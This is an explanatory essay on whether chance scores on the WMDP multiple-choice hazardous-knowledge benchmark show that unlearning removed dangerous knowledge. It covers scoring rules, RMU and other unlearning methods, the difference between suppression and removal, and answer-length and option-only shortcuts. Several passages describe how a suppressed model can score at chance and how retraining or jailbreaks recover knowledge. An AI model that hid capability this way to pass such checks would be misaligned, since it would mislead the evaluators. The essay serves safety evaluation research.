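# Multiple-choice hazardous-knowledge tests as evidence that a language model has lost dangerous capability

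## What are these tests, and what is a chance score taken to show?

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a public test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so the chance score, which a model would get by guessing at random, is about 25%. Researchers use the test to estimate roughly how much weapons-relevant knowledge a large language model has. They also use it to measure unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked some chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities. When an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP falls to about 25%, developers and researchers often conclude that the dangerous knowledge is gone. Whether the score supports that conclusion depends on what the questions ask and how software turns the model's output into a score.

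### How the questions came about

Li, Pan and colleagues assembled the test for *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) with a consortium of academics and technical consultants, at a cost of more than $200,000. The group included people from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation; and Scale AI, a data company. The researchers objected that existing tests for dangerous capability were private and narrow. A developer might check whether its model could help with one kind of attack, but nobody outside the company could repeat the check or use it to try out a remedy. A four-option test is cheap to run and needs no expert grader.

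The first public release had 4,157 questions. The version that Li and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference in July 2024 has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A few charts in the 2024 paper are still based on the first release.

The questions are based on threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attack happens, and cover what an attacker would need to know along the way. The biology account begins with an idea and goes through a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning before any release. The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an intrusion: reconnaissance, finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it, using the tool, and keeping control afterwards. The chemistry questions run from obtaining materials to transport and use. At least two experts from different organisations checked every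 question.

Coverage is uneven in places. About 1,240 of the cybersecurity questions belong to the stage of finding weaknesses and building tools, where Li and colleagues saw high potential for AI to help. Many of these require the model to interpret code or a network packet, so part of the cybersecurity score measures a skill rather than recall of facts. The largest chemistry category, with 127 questions, is general knowledge.

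WMDP deliberately leaves out the most dangerous material, because publishing questions and answers about it would help attackers. Li and colleagues collected questions on knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the hazardous knowledge. They divided knowledge into three bands: general science that a model should keep, such as the role of mitochondria in the cell; expert topics close to the danger, which WMDP tests; and the weapons knowledge itself. They dropped any question that a domain expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped check the whole set against US export controls. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the dropped biology questions as a private set for checking the public ones. WMDP is therefore a proxy in the literal sense, because even a perfect measurement of what a model knows about its topics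 would not directly measure the model's weapons knowledge.

### How software reads an answer out of a model

A WMDP item looks much like an item in a school exam. Here is an invented, harmless one in the same layout:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about biology.

Which gas makes bread dough rise as yeast ferments the sugar in it?
A. Oxygen
B. Carbon dioxide
C. Nitrogen
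D. Helium
Answer:
```

The text stops at "Answer:" and the model has to carry on from there. A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. To produce a sentence, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a longer continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

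$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. There are several ways to get from here to a mark on a test.

**Letter scoring** compares the probabilities of just four tokens, the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as the model's answer:

$$\hat{\ell}=\arg\max_{\ell\,\in\,\{A,B,C,D\}}\pi(\ell\mid x)$$

Li and colleagues scored WMDP this way, using standard open-source evaluation software and giving the model no worked examples. The rule compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters and ignores every other token. If a model puts 99% of its probability on a nonsense symbol, the software still records an answer by comparing the letters' shares of the remaining 1%.

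**Answer-text scoring** asks which option's full text is most probable after the question. Longer texts start at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies in another number below one, so the usual score averages the log-probability over the tokens of the option $a$:

$$s(a)=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log\pi(a_i\mid x,\,a_{<i})$$

The option with the highest $s(a)$ counts as the answer. Suppose a model gives "Oxygen", a single token, a probability of 0.08, and gives the two tokens of "Carbon dioxide" 0.10 and 0.50. Multiplying the two gives carbon dioxide 0.05, so oxygen would win only because it has fewer tokens. The correction replaces the product with a per-token average (a geometric mean) of about 0.22, so carbon dioxide wins. Some software corrects for the number of characters instead of tokens, which can change the winner in close cases. Researchers call the method cloze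 scoring when the prompt shows the question without the options.

**Open-ended generation** removes the answer options. The model writes its own answer to the question about bread dough, and a person or a second model judges whether that answer is right. This is slower, and the judge can make mistakes, but it is the only one of these procedures that resembles how people use a chatbot.

Li and colleagues justified letter scoring by describing an attacker who reaches the model through a company's interface, and so sees output tokens and their scores but not the model's internals. That is a good argument for testing outputs. It's less clear why it favours testing letters over sentences, since an attacker would presumably want sentences.

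### Unlearning, and how RMU does it

Unlearning methods generally work with two bodies of data: a forget set, whose knowledge is to go, and a retain set, whose knowledge is to stay. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the common form of the training objective as a sum of two losses, a loss being a number that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\mathcal{L}_f]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\mathcal{L}_r]$$

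The weight $\lambda$ reflects how much the developer cares about keeping the rest of the model unchanged. Methods differ mostly in the forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$.

Li and colleagues published a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) along with WMDP. RMU acts on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next.

1. Draw a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one and keep it fixed for the whole of training.
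2. Feed the model text from the forget set, read off the activations at one chosen layer, and penalise their squared distance from $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The multiplier $c$ sets how large the activations should become.
3. Feed text from the retain set both to the model and to a frozen copy of the original, and penalise the squared distance between the two sets of activations.
4. Add the penalties, with a weight $\alpha$ on the retain part, and adjust the chosen layer and the two layers before it so that the total shrinks. Repeat for a few hundred batches of text, alternating between biology and cybersecurity.

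Averaged over the tokens $t$ of each text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|M_{\text{new}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|M_{\text{new}}(t)-M_{\text{old}}(t)\|_2^2$$

where $M(t)$ stands for the activations at the chosen layer. After training, hazardous text sets off outsized activations early in the network, and the later layers can make little of them. Most other text passes through nearly unchanged.

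The method was first called CUT, for Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. That version pushed activations towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's thinking. Li and colleagues later found that the effect came from the size of the activations, so they substituted a random direction and renamed the method.

The forget set for biology was a collection of research papers from the PubMed database, including the papers behind the WMDP questions. The questions themselves were not used in training. The retain set was Wikitext, a body of Wikipedia articles. Nothing in the loss refers to questions, answers or option letters. RMU disturbs the way a model processes a certain kind of text, and any change in its test accuracy is an indirect result of that.

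Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, works on the outputs instead, training the model to make forget-set answers less likely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

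The fraction compares the answer's current probability with its probability in the original model, and $\beta$ controls how smoothly the loss responds. Once an answer has become much less likely, its gradient shrinks, which limits the damage to the rest of the model.

Circuit breaking is closely related to RMU. On harmful text, it penalises any remaining alignment between the new activations and the original ones, which turns the activations away from their old direction without pushing them towards a fixed target. A retain penalty keeps the activations on other text close to the original ones.

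In data filtering, developers leave hazardous documents out of the training data so that the model never learns their contents and has nothing to unlearn. Li and colleagues pointed out that most people who use a model have no say in its training data, and an attacker may put the missing material back by training the model further.

### What happened in 2024

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three openly available chat models, Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. They then used MMLU, a broad exam of school, university and professional subjects, to see what knowledge the models had kept. MMLU has the same four-option format, and they scored it by the same letter rule. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after RMU.

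| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

This was a real improvement over earlier methods. Of the three older unlearning methods tried on Zephyr-7B, the one that lowered the biology score most brought it down only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by seven points. The chemistry scores serve as a rough control. The researchers did not apply RMU to chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities, and the chemistry scores barely changed. So the models had not simply lost the ability to take multiple-choice tests.

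None of the six biology and cybersecurity scores is at chance, though the authors fairly described those of Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B as near random accuracy. Guessing on the 1,273 biology questions would give a score within about 2.4 points of 25% about 95% of the time, and the biology scores are roughly 6 to 9 points above 25%. Some of that excess could be leftover knowledge, and some could come from shortcuts, which are cues in the options that let a model choose correctly without the knowledge.

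The MMLU averages also hide large drops in particular subjects. On MMLU's virology questions, Zephyr-7B fell from 52.4% to 25.9% and Yi-34B from 57.2% to 22.3%. Yi-34B's accuracy in computer security fell from 84% to 46%, while accuracy in college biology fell by at most five points in any of the models. RMU's developers acknowledged that it had impaired introductory knowledge they wanted to keep.

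The WMDP Benchmark also reports tests other than letter accuracy. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to pick the right option from the unlearned model's activations, did only slightly better than guessing. An automated attack got past the original Yi-34B's refusals in under 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, though it was tried on only two prompts. However, when another model, Mistral-7B, was unlearned with RMU and then trained further on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP score recovered. The paper's threat model therefore focuses on models that stay on a company's own servers.

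### From a score to a claim about danger

Li and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from low WMDP scores than from high ones. They wrote that a model that scores well is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps of an attack, but that models that score badly "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". In their introduction, they omitted "likely" and wrote that unlearned models "lack the hazardous knowledge necessary to enable malicious users", even after a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals.

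People usually treat a pass, rather than a fail, as the informative exam result, because a pass is decent evidence that the candidate knows the subject, while a fail may result from ignorance, poor sleep or a misread instruction. To treat a fail as evidence of ignorance, one has to rule out the other causes.

Two recent papers still interpret the score as it was interpreted in 2024, though two papers are too few to show how common this is. Li, Wang and colleagues wrote that WMDP accuracies closer to 0.25 "indicate more randomized responses and thus stronger unlearning", and they reported 0.26 on biology for their own method as a success. Gu and colleagues also hoped for accuracy near 25%, and wrote that RMU had "successfully erased the target knowledge". Both groups recognized problems with measuring unlearning. Li, Wang and colleagues spent much of their paper showing that a model can do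 well on other automatic scores while still giving the forgotten fact in different words. Gu and colleagues warned that low accuracy alone does not show whether a model will admit its ignorance when asked a free-form question. Even so, both groups relied on the multiple-choice score to establish that a model had forgotten its WMDP material.

Written out, the reasoning is a chain of four statements:

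1. The model scores about 25% on WMDP.
2. So the model no longer has the knowledge that the questions test.
3. So the model cannot give useful help on dangerous topics when it writes freely.
4. So people who use the model are less able to do harm than they would be with the original.

Concluding from a chance score that a model has lost hazardous knowledge requires distinguishing removal from suppression. Removed knowledge is no longer in the model, and nobody can recover it without teaching it to the model again. Suppressed knowledge is still in the model but does not appear in some or all of its outputs. Letter scoring examines a single token after a fixed prompt, so a score of 25% is compatible with both.

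WMDP is a proxy that covers neighbours and components of the dangerous material, so moving from statement 2 to statement 3 assumes that a model without that knowledge would also be unhelpful on the rest of that material. Written help also draws on general science and reasoning, which unlearning tries to leave intact. Statement 4 is about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. Uplift depends on who the person is and what other resources they have.

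Statement 3 could also hold without statement 2. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and suppresses the knowledge so thoroughly that no prompt gets it out, users are in much the same position as if it had been removed. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, so it matters a great deal whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

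## Why might failing to choose the right answer imply failing to write it?

Anyone who can write, without help, that carbon dioxide makes bread dough rise can also pick "Carbon dioxide" from a list of four gases. It seems to follow that a model that can't pick the right answer from a list couldn't have written it either. This is the best argument for treating a chance score as a sign of safety. If it holds, WMDP is an easier version of the task that worries people, so a model that fails WMDP will also fail that task.

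Researchers sometimes take this step without arguing for it. Gu and colleagues write that a lower score indicates stronger unlearning because "the model is less able to recall the targeted knowledge", although a multiple-choice question only requires the model to recognise the answer. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) state an underlying assumption that a model which has unlearned a subject will score at the guessing rate. They conclude that an accuracy close to 0.25 "indicates successful unlearning". But that conclusion requires the converse, that a model scoring at the guessing rate has unlearned the subject. The argument from recognition is meant to support this converse.

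### Choosing is usually easier than writing

Picking one option out of four takes at most two bits of information, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers. Writing the answer takes more, because the model has to choose the right words from everything it could say. The options also help the model, since it can discard any that conflict with what it knows.

Measurements on ordinary models, which have not undergone unlearning, support this inference. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on the same 150 news questions in two forms. The models got 86.9% right when they chose from five options, but only 70.2% to 71.1%, depending on the grader, when they had to produce the answer themselves. The paper attributes the gap mainly to recognition being easier than recall, and partly to elimination, and it treats the multiple-choice scores as upper bounds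 on performance in open conversation. A safety test needs an upper bound because a low one limits how well the model can do at the harder task of writing the answer.

The gap was wider for calculations. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models scored 30 to 45 points higher when they chose an option than when they wrote code to compute the answer to the same problem. After two corrections, one of which accepted near misses, the gap was still 20 to 39 points. Some of the extra marks came from responses in which a model worked out a badly wrong value, sometimes remarked that it was not among the options, and then chose the nearest one. Part of the remaining gap may be due to the difficulty of writing a program that runs, which some of the models could not do well. Even so, choosing the nearest option matters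 for unlearning, because it means that a garbled memory can be enough to earn the mark, and a model that scores at chance apparently lacks even a garbled memory.

Evidence from human students is similar, though thin. *Can Free-Response Questions Be Approximated by Multiple-Choice Equivalents?* (2016) compared two quantitative questions in both formats, with one class seeing the options and an equivalent class not seeing them. Students who did better on the final exam also did better on these questions in either format. The match between formats depended strongly on the wrong options, which reflected common student mistakes. Wrong options that were easy to rule out would let people pass without the knowledge. They would also make failure stronger evidence that someone lacked the knowledge, since even an easy elimination would have helped.

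All of these comparisons are between averages, but the argument works only if a model can choose the right answer to every question it can answer in writing. Even with an average gap of 16 points, there could be a few questions on which the model writes the right answer but picks the wrong option. Such cases are probably uncommon in an intact model, but we can't assume the same of a model that was deliberately altered to do badly on the topic.

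### From a score to a number of known answers

A simple model of guessing turns accuracy into an estimate of knowledge. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and always gets those right. On the remaining share, $1-k$, it guesses evenly among the four options and is right a quarter of the time. Its expected accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{a-0.25}{0.75}$$

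An accuracy of 30% gives $k = 0.05/0.75$, or about 6.7%. On the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP, that is about 85 known answers. The model gets around 382 right, and under the formula the other 297 or so are lucky guesses.

The table applies the formula to the biology scores that Li and colleagues reported before and after RMU.

| Model | Estimated known answers before RMU | Estimated known answers after RMU |
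|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 657 (51.6%) | 105 (8.3%) |
| Yi-34B | 854 (67.1%) | 97 (7.6%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 845 (66.4%) | 153 (12.0%) |

Correcting for guessing makes RMU look more effective than the raw scores do. Zephyr-7B's raw accuracy roughly halved, but the estimated share of questions it could answer without guessing fell by 84%. For the other two models, that share fell by 89% and 82%.

The same correction can estimate how much of a format gap comes from luck. With five options, the chance rate is 20%, so the 86.9% multiple-choice score in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* corresponds to knowing about 83.6% of the answers. Lucky guesses therefore account for only about 3 points of the 16-point gap between choosing and writing answers. Most of the rest presumably comes from recognizing right answers and eliminating wrong ones.

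Even a score of exactly 25% doesn't bring the estimate firmly down to zero. If a model guesses on all $n$ questions, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{n}}$$

which for 1,273 questions is about 1.2 percentage points, giving a 95% margin of about 2.4 points either way. Dividing 2.4 points by 0.75 gives 3.2%, or about 40 questions. So a model could know some 40 of the biology answers and still score 25% through slightly bad luck on the others. For the 1,987 cybersecurity questions the corresponding number is about 50, and for the 408 chemistry questions it is about 23.

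Knowing 40 answers scattered over the whole test might matter very little, but it would matter more if they all fell within one topic. One of the biology categories has 135 questions, and a model that knew 40 of them would be expected to score about 47% there. Scores by category would show a cluster like that, which the overall score can hide.

Partial knowledge also raises a model's score. A model that could rule out one of the four options on every question and guess among the other three would score about 33% without knowing a single answer. Zephyr-7B's 31.2% after RMU could come from knowing 105 answers and guessing the rest, or from knowing none and ruling out one option on about three quarters of the questions. If a model's true score is at chance, that therefore seems to exclude vague familiarity as well as firm knowledge.

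### What the argument takes for granted

To get from the score to what a model can write, four things have to be true:

- Choosing and writing draw on the same knowledge.
- The intervention damaged that knowledge, and left the ability to choose intact.
- When the model doesn't know an answer, it guesses evenly among the options.
- The questions are a fair sample of the knowledge that matters.

A model can know some of the answers and still score at chance if it doesn't guess evenly on the rest. Suppose it knows the answers to 100 of the biology questions, is confidently wrong on 300 others and guesses evenly on the remaining 873. Its expected score is exactly 25%, the same as if it knew nothing. A model may also favour particular options for reasons unrelated to their truth, which would change the score expected from a model that knows nothing.

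It is harder to establish what the intervention damaged, because choosing a letter requires more than having stored the fact. The model has to read the options, match one of them to the stored fact, and connect that option to its letter. A fault at any of these steps lowers the score, even though a written answer needs none of them. The comparison with a human exam is weakest here, because an examiner can normally assume that a candidate who knows the answer can tick the right box.

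A model can score at chance without having lost any knowledge. Liu and colleagues achieve this with a method that leaves the model unaltered, so every fact is still in the weights. A separate classifier checks each prompt. If the prompt belongs to a forbidden topic, software adds noise to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens as they enter the model. For WMDP, the researchers tuned the amount of noise on 100 questions written by GPT-4, and their method allows random guessing as the tuning target on tests of this kind. Zephyr-7B's biology score fell from 64.2% to 24.7%, while its MMLU score stayed at 58.9%. With the same noise setting, the biology score of DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a model with 236 billion parameters, fell from 76.5% to 23.2%. These biology scores are closer to chance than RMU's.

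Liu and colleagues describe their aim as a weak form of unlearning that concerns outputs, and they warn that anyone who holds the weights can leave out the classifier. A noisy prompt would presumably spoil a written answer as well, so a model running on a company's own servers that fails to choose the right answer might also fail to write it, provided the classifier flags the question. In an out-of-distribution check for WMDP, the classifier missed about 27% of the prompts that it should have flagged.

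Simply instructing the model in its prompt not to answer questions on the topic correctly had almost no effect on Zephyr-7B, but it lowered Yi-34B's biology score from 76.2% to 43.0%. Under the guessing formula, this would be a fall from about 869 known answers to about 306, even though an instruction in a prompt does not erase knowledge from a model.

RMU does change the weights, and there is some evidence that it leaves the general ability to choose an answer intact. Models treated with RMU still do well on MMLU, which has the same format. They can also still hold a conversation. Zephyr-7B's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn dialogue that GPT-4 grades, fell only from 7.33 to 7.10. Li and colleagues also tried RMU on harmless subjects, using passages from textbooks with most of the exercises removed. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 60.2% to 27.3% in economics and from 56.7% to 27.8%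 in law. Since the training text was mostly ordinary exposition, RMU is very unlikely to have worked by teaching the model to fail exams.

RMU isn't precise, though. Unlearning law also lowered the model's score in jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, from 71.3% to 37.0%. And good results on other subjects can't rule out a fault that appears only on the target subject. RMU inflates the activations when the model reads hazardous text, so a WMDP question inflates them just before the model has to answer with a letter. This could impair the model's ability to choose an answer on those questions alone.

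### The withheld questions and the probes

Li and colleagues ran two checks that bear on these assumptions. The first used the 122 sensitive biology questions they had kept private. If WMDP is a good proxy, a model's accuracy on the private questions should move with its accuracy on the public ones. This held for Zephyr-7B, whose scores on the two sets were close to each other both before and after RMU. An earlier version of the paper, which used RMU's predecessor, CUT, reported the same pattern for Yi-34B as well.

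This is decent evidence that the public questions are a fair sample, since RMU also lowered accuracy on the questions considered too dangerous to publish. But the check used only 122 questions, so the 95% margin around a chance score is nearly 8 points, and a model could know about a dozen of the answers and still score within it. The check also covers only one or two models, each at two points, which is little data for a correlation.

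The private questions were also multiple-choice, and Li and colleagues scored them by the same letter rule. The check can therefore test whether WMDP covers the knowledge in the private questions, but not whether the result depends on the format. If RMU had only broken the model's ability to pick a letter after reading about dangerous biology, both scores would still have fallen together. Li and colleagues cite this check as showing that models with lower scores "are less capable for malicious use", but they measured only a drop in accuracy on another set of multiple-choice questions.

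The second check used linear probes. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations for each of the four options and picks the option with the highest total. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions, tested them on the other half, and repeated this for every layer of the models treated with RMU. None of the probes did much better than chance.

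That counts against one simple version of suppression, in which the model still works out the right option but doesn't output its letter. If the right option were plainly marked in the activations, a probe should have found it. But this kind of probe detects only information that a weighted sum can pick up. It also had only about 636 biology questions to learn from, while the activations at each layer contain thousands of numbers, so it might miss a faint signal. The result is therefore good evidence that no obvious trace of the answer remained, but weaker evidence that the knowledge was gone. Other ways of reading or reviving the model's knowledge might give a different result.

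Liu and colleagues also counted 25% probe accuracy as success, but they trained their probe on the model's output scores instead of its internal activations. This test is less demanding because the probe can't detect knowledge that doesn't show up in the output scores.

### The practical case

Researchers would have reasons to use WMDP even if they doubted parts of the argument. It is cheap to run, and the usual software fixes the wording of the prompt, so separate groups can compare their results. For example, Liu and colleagues' biology scores for RMU on Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B are all within two points of those Li and colleagues published. A multiple-choice run also produces only a list of letters, which avoids the collection of possibly dangerous text that a test with written answers about pathogens would leave behind.

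The test also works on models that can't hold a conversation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test the effect of filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. They skipped the training that turns a model into a chatbot, because answering single questions doesn't require it. They trained their unfiltered comparison model only until it reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and used the rest of their computing budget for the filtering experiments. By the guessing formula, a model that scores 50% answers about a third of the questions from knowledge, so there was measurable knowledge for filtering to prevent. Asking such a model for an essay would have revealed much less, since a poor essay might only mean that the model had never learned to follow instructions.

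Li and colleagues were more cautious about the score when discussing its limits than in their introduction. They wrote that multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model will give a user the information in a helpful and timely way, and that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning. They thought tests based on open-ended conversation might be more promising for future models. They also suggested using WMDP for screening, with models that score above some threshold going on to a fuller evaluation, for instance by biosecurity experts trying to draw out dangerous help. This screening would take up some of the experts' time with models whose scores were mistakenly high, and it would keep them from ever examining a model whose score was mistakenly low.

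## What would a model that never learned the material score?

Random guessing on four-option questions gives an average score of 25%. A language model that has never read about a topic may score higher, because the options often differ in ways that give the answer away. If such models score well above 25%, the guessing formula overestimates what models know, and ignorance alone doesn't explain a score of exactly 25%.

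### Answering with the question hidden

Here is an invented set of options on a harmless subject, without its question:

```
A. It dries the dough.
B. It bleaches the flour.
C. It releases carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps, so the dough usually rises before baking.
D. It cools the oven.
```

Most people would pick C because it is the longest and most carefully worded of the four answers, and the others are a little silly. Test writers probably create this pattern without meaning to, because only the correct answer needs the extra words that make it strictly true.

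WMDP's biology questions have the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, put the figure at 42%. Different ways of measuring length or breaking ties might account for the gap. Either way, the rule involves no biology at all. Yet putting 46% into the guessing formula gives

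$$k=\frac{0.46-0.25}{0.75}=0.28$$

so the formula would credit a rule that only compares lengths with knowing 28% of the answers, or about 356 of the 1,273. The three models that Li and colleagues treated with RMU scored 12 to 15 points below this rule.

Language models can use more than the length of the options to guess the answer. O'Brien and colleagues showed three models the WMDP answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. The models might have memorised the answers from a copy of WMDP in their training data, but that is unlikely for Llama 3.3, the highest scorer. Its training data reportedly stop in December 2023, and WMDP came out in March 2024.

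Some of this accuracy surely comes from knowledge. A model that knows biology can reject an option that states something false, whatever the question was. So we can't use the scores of these three large, unaltered models to determine what a model that never learned the material would score.

Questions about invented people avoid that problem. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, used a test called TOFU, whose questions concern authors who do not exist. Gemma 2 9B scored above 63% on its multiple-choice questions before any training on the authors. One question mentions a novelist's Chilean background, and only one of the six options says that her books draw on Chile. The others say she writes about subjects such as Japanese gardens or the Australian outback, and some even include wording that labels them as incorrect. Guessing at random on a question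 like that would be right about 17% of the time. Easley and Farquhar removed the questions that the model could answer this way. WMDP's wrong options are better than these, so the 63% doesn't apply to it, but the result shows that a model can answer many multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing any relevant facts.

### Shuffling and filtering the questions

A common precaution is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders, and to count the answer as known only if the model gets it right every time. This catches a model that favours a particular letter, but not one that guesses from cues in the wording, because reordering the options doesn't change their wording.

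Farrell and colleagues tested each question with its answer options in all 24 possible orders to find questions whose answers their model had learned. Gemma 2B, a small chat model, answered 172 of the biology questions correctly in every order. When they deleted the question text, it still chose the correct option in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172, and in at least 20 orders for 72. They also noticed that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct in WMDP, and that Gemma 2B chose that option even when shuffling had put it first.

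*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) is a much larger study of shuffling, using 11,990 four-option law questions that Ukraine publishes for candidates for appeal-court judgeships. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given only the options, in eight random orders, and chose the correct one 38.3% of the time. It was correct in all eight orders on 11.8% of the questions.

Ovcharov compares that 11.8% (1,419 questions) with the 0.2 questions that independent guessing would produce. This comparison slightly overstates the evidence of knowledge, because a model with a firm but baseless preference for one wording would choose it in every order and be right every time on about a quarter of such questions. The average of 38.3% does show that the choices were informed, since baseless preferences would average 25%.

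Picking the longest option hardly helped on this exam, where it is correct only 27.8% of the time. Searching for the options' wording in 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation did worse than random guessing, because the search usually failed to single out one option. Ovcharov concluded that the model was choosing whichever option sounded most like real law. If so, trimming WMDP's right answers to the length of the wrong ones wouldn't be enough to fix the benchmark.

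The obvious remedy, dropping the questions that one model can answer blind, does not work for every model. Ovcharov dropped those that Haiku got right in at least five of the eight orders, which left 8,128. Haiku's blind score on these was 20.4%, but GPT-5.6, which was not used to select them, scored 51.5%. Of the eighteen models not used in the filtering, four still scored 8 to 27 points higher than their letter habits could explain, and the others scored at most about 3 points higher. Some of GPT-5.6's gain may come from real knowledge of the law, because the wrong options often misstate a statute. But it answered without seeing the question, so its score is weak evidence of whether it could apply that law to a case.

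Rewriting the wrong options didn't work either. The blind score fell to 16.8%, which means the right answers had become recognisable as the ones to avoid. Another law exam, LEXam, didn't have the leak. Its options have the form "i and iii" and refer back to statements in the question.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered WMDP similarly, removing the 405 biology questions that all three of their models answered correctly from the options alone. They called the other 868 the robust subset. If the models had been guessing independently, they would have agreed on the right answer to only about 20 questions.

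Llama 3.3's published score of 54.67% is 696 correct answers. Without the 405 questions this filter removed, it has 291 correct out of 868, or 33.5%. The same subtraction gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. An equally skilled model that wasn't used to build the filter would probably score higher, because the filter removed exactly the questions that all three of these models got right. So even on the robust subset, it isn't safe to assume that a model with no knowledge of the material would score 25%.

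O'Brien and colleagues also built a cloze subset, in which the model sees each question without the answer options, so it can't compare them or eliminate any. Some questions make no sense without the options, such as those that include "All of the above" or ask which of the following is the most effective. They used OpenAI's o3 model to identify 197 such questions and excluded them, which left 1,076.

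### Models that never read the documents

Ideally, we would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the dangerous material. The *Deep Ignorance* models of O'Brien and colleagues come close. They have the same size and architecture, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included extra scientific and instructional text.

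The researchers trained the unfiltered model on all the documents. For the strong filter, they had a language model extract technical terms from papers in WMDP's biology forget set, kept 6,178 of the terms, and dropped every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter was the same in the first stage, but in the second a trained classifier checked the flagged documents and restored many of them, so 4.96% were removed. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once to make up the difference in tokens.

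Filtering lowered accuracy on general tests only slightly. MMLU accuracy was 44.92% without filtering and 43.21% with the strong filter, and the average over four general tests fell from 56.05% to 55.53%. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
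| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

(The strong filter's two subset scores actually imply about 39.3% overall, and elsewhere the paper gives its robust score as 35.37%. Differences this small don't matter here.)

The model trained without the flagged documents scored 39.91%, which is equivalent to knowing 253 of the answers under the guessing formula. It scored almost twice the chance rate on the shortcut questions.

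The shortcut questions test more than style, though. The strong filter lowered the score on them by 24 points, against 8.5 points on the robust questions. If length were the only cue, filtering out some virology papers should hardly have changed the score. Familiarity with a field seems to help a model spot the plausible option, so the shortcut probably depends partly on knowledge.

The filtered models might also have scored lower because the filter had removed practice questions along with the biology. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set, screened with the same list of terms. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points. So a lack of practice with the test format does not explain the filtered model's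 score of about 40%.

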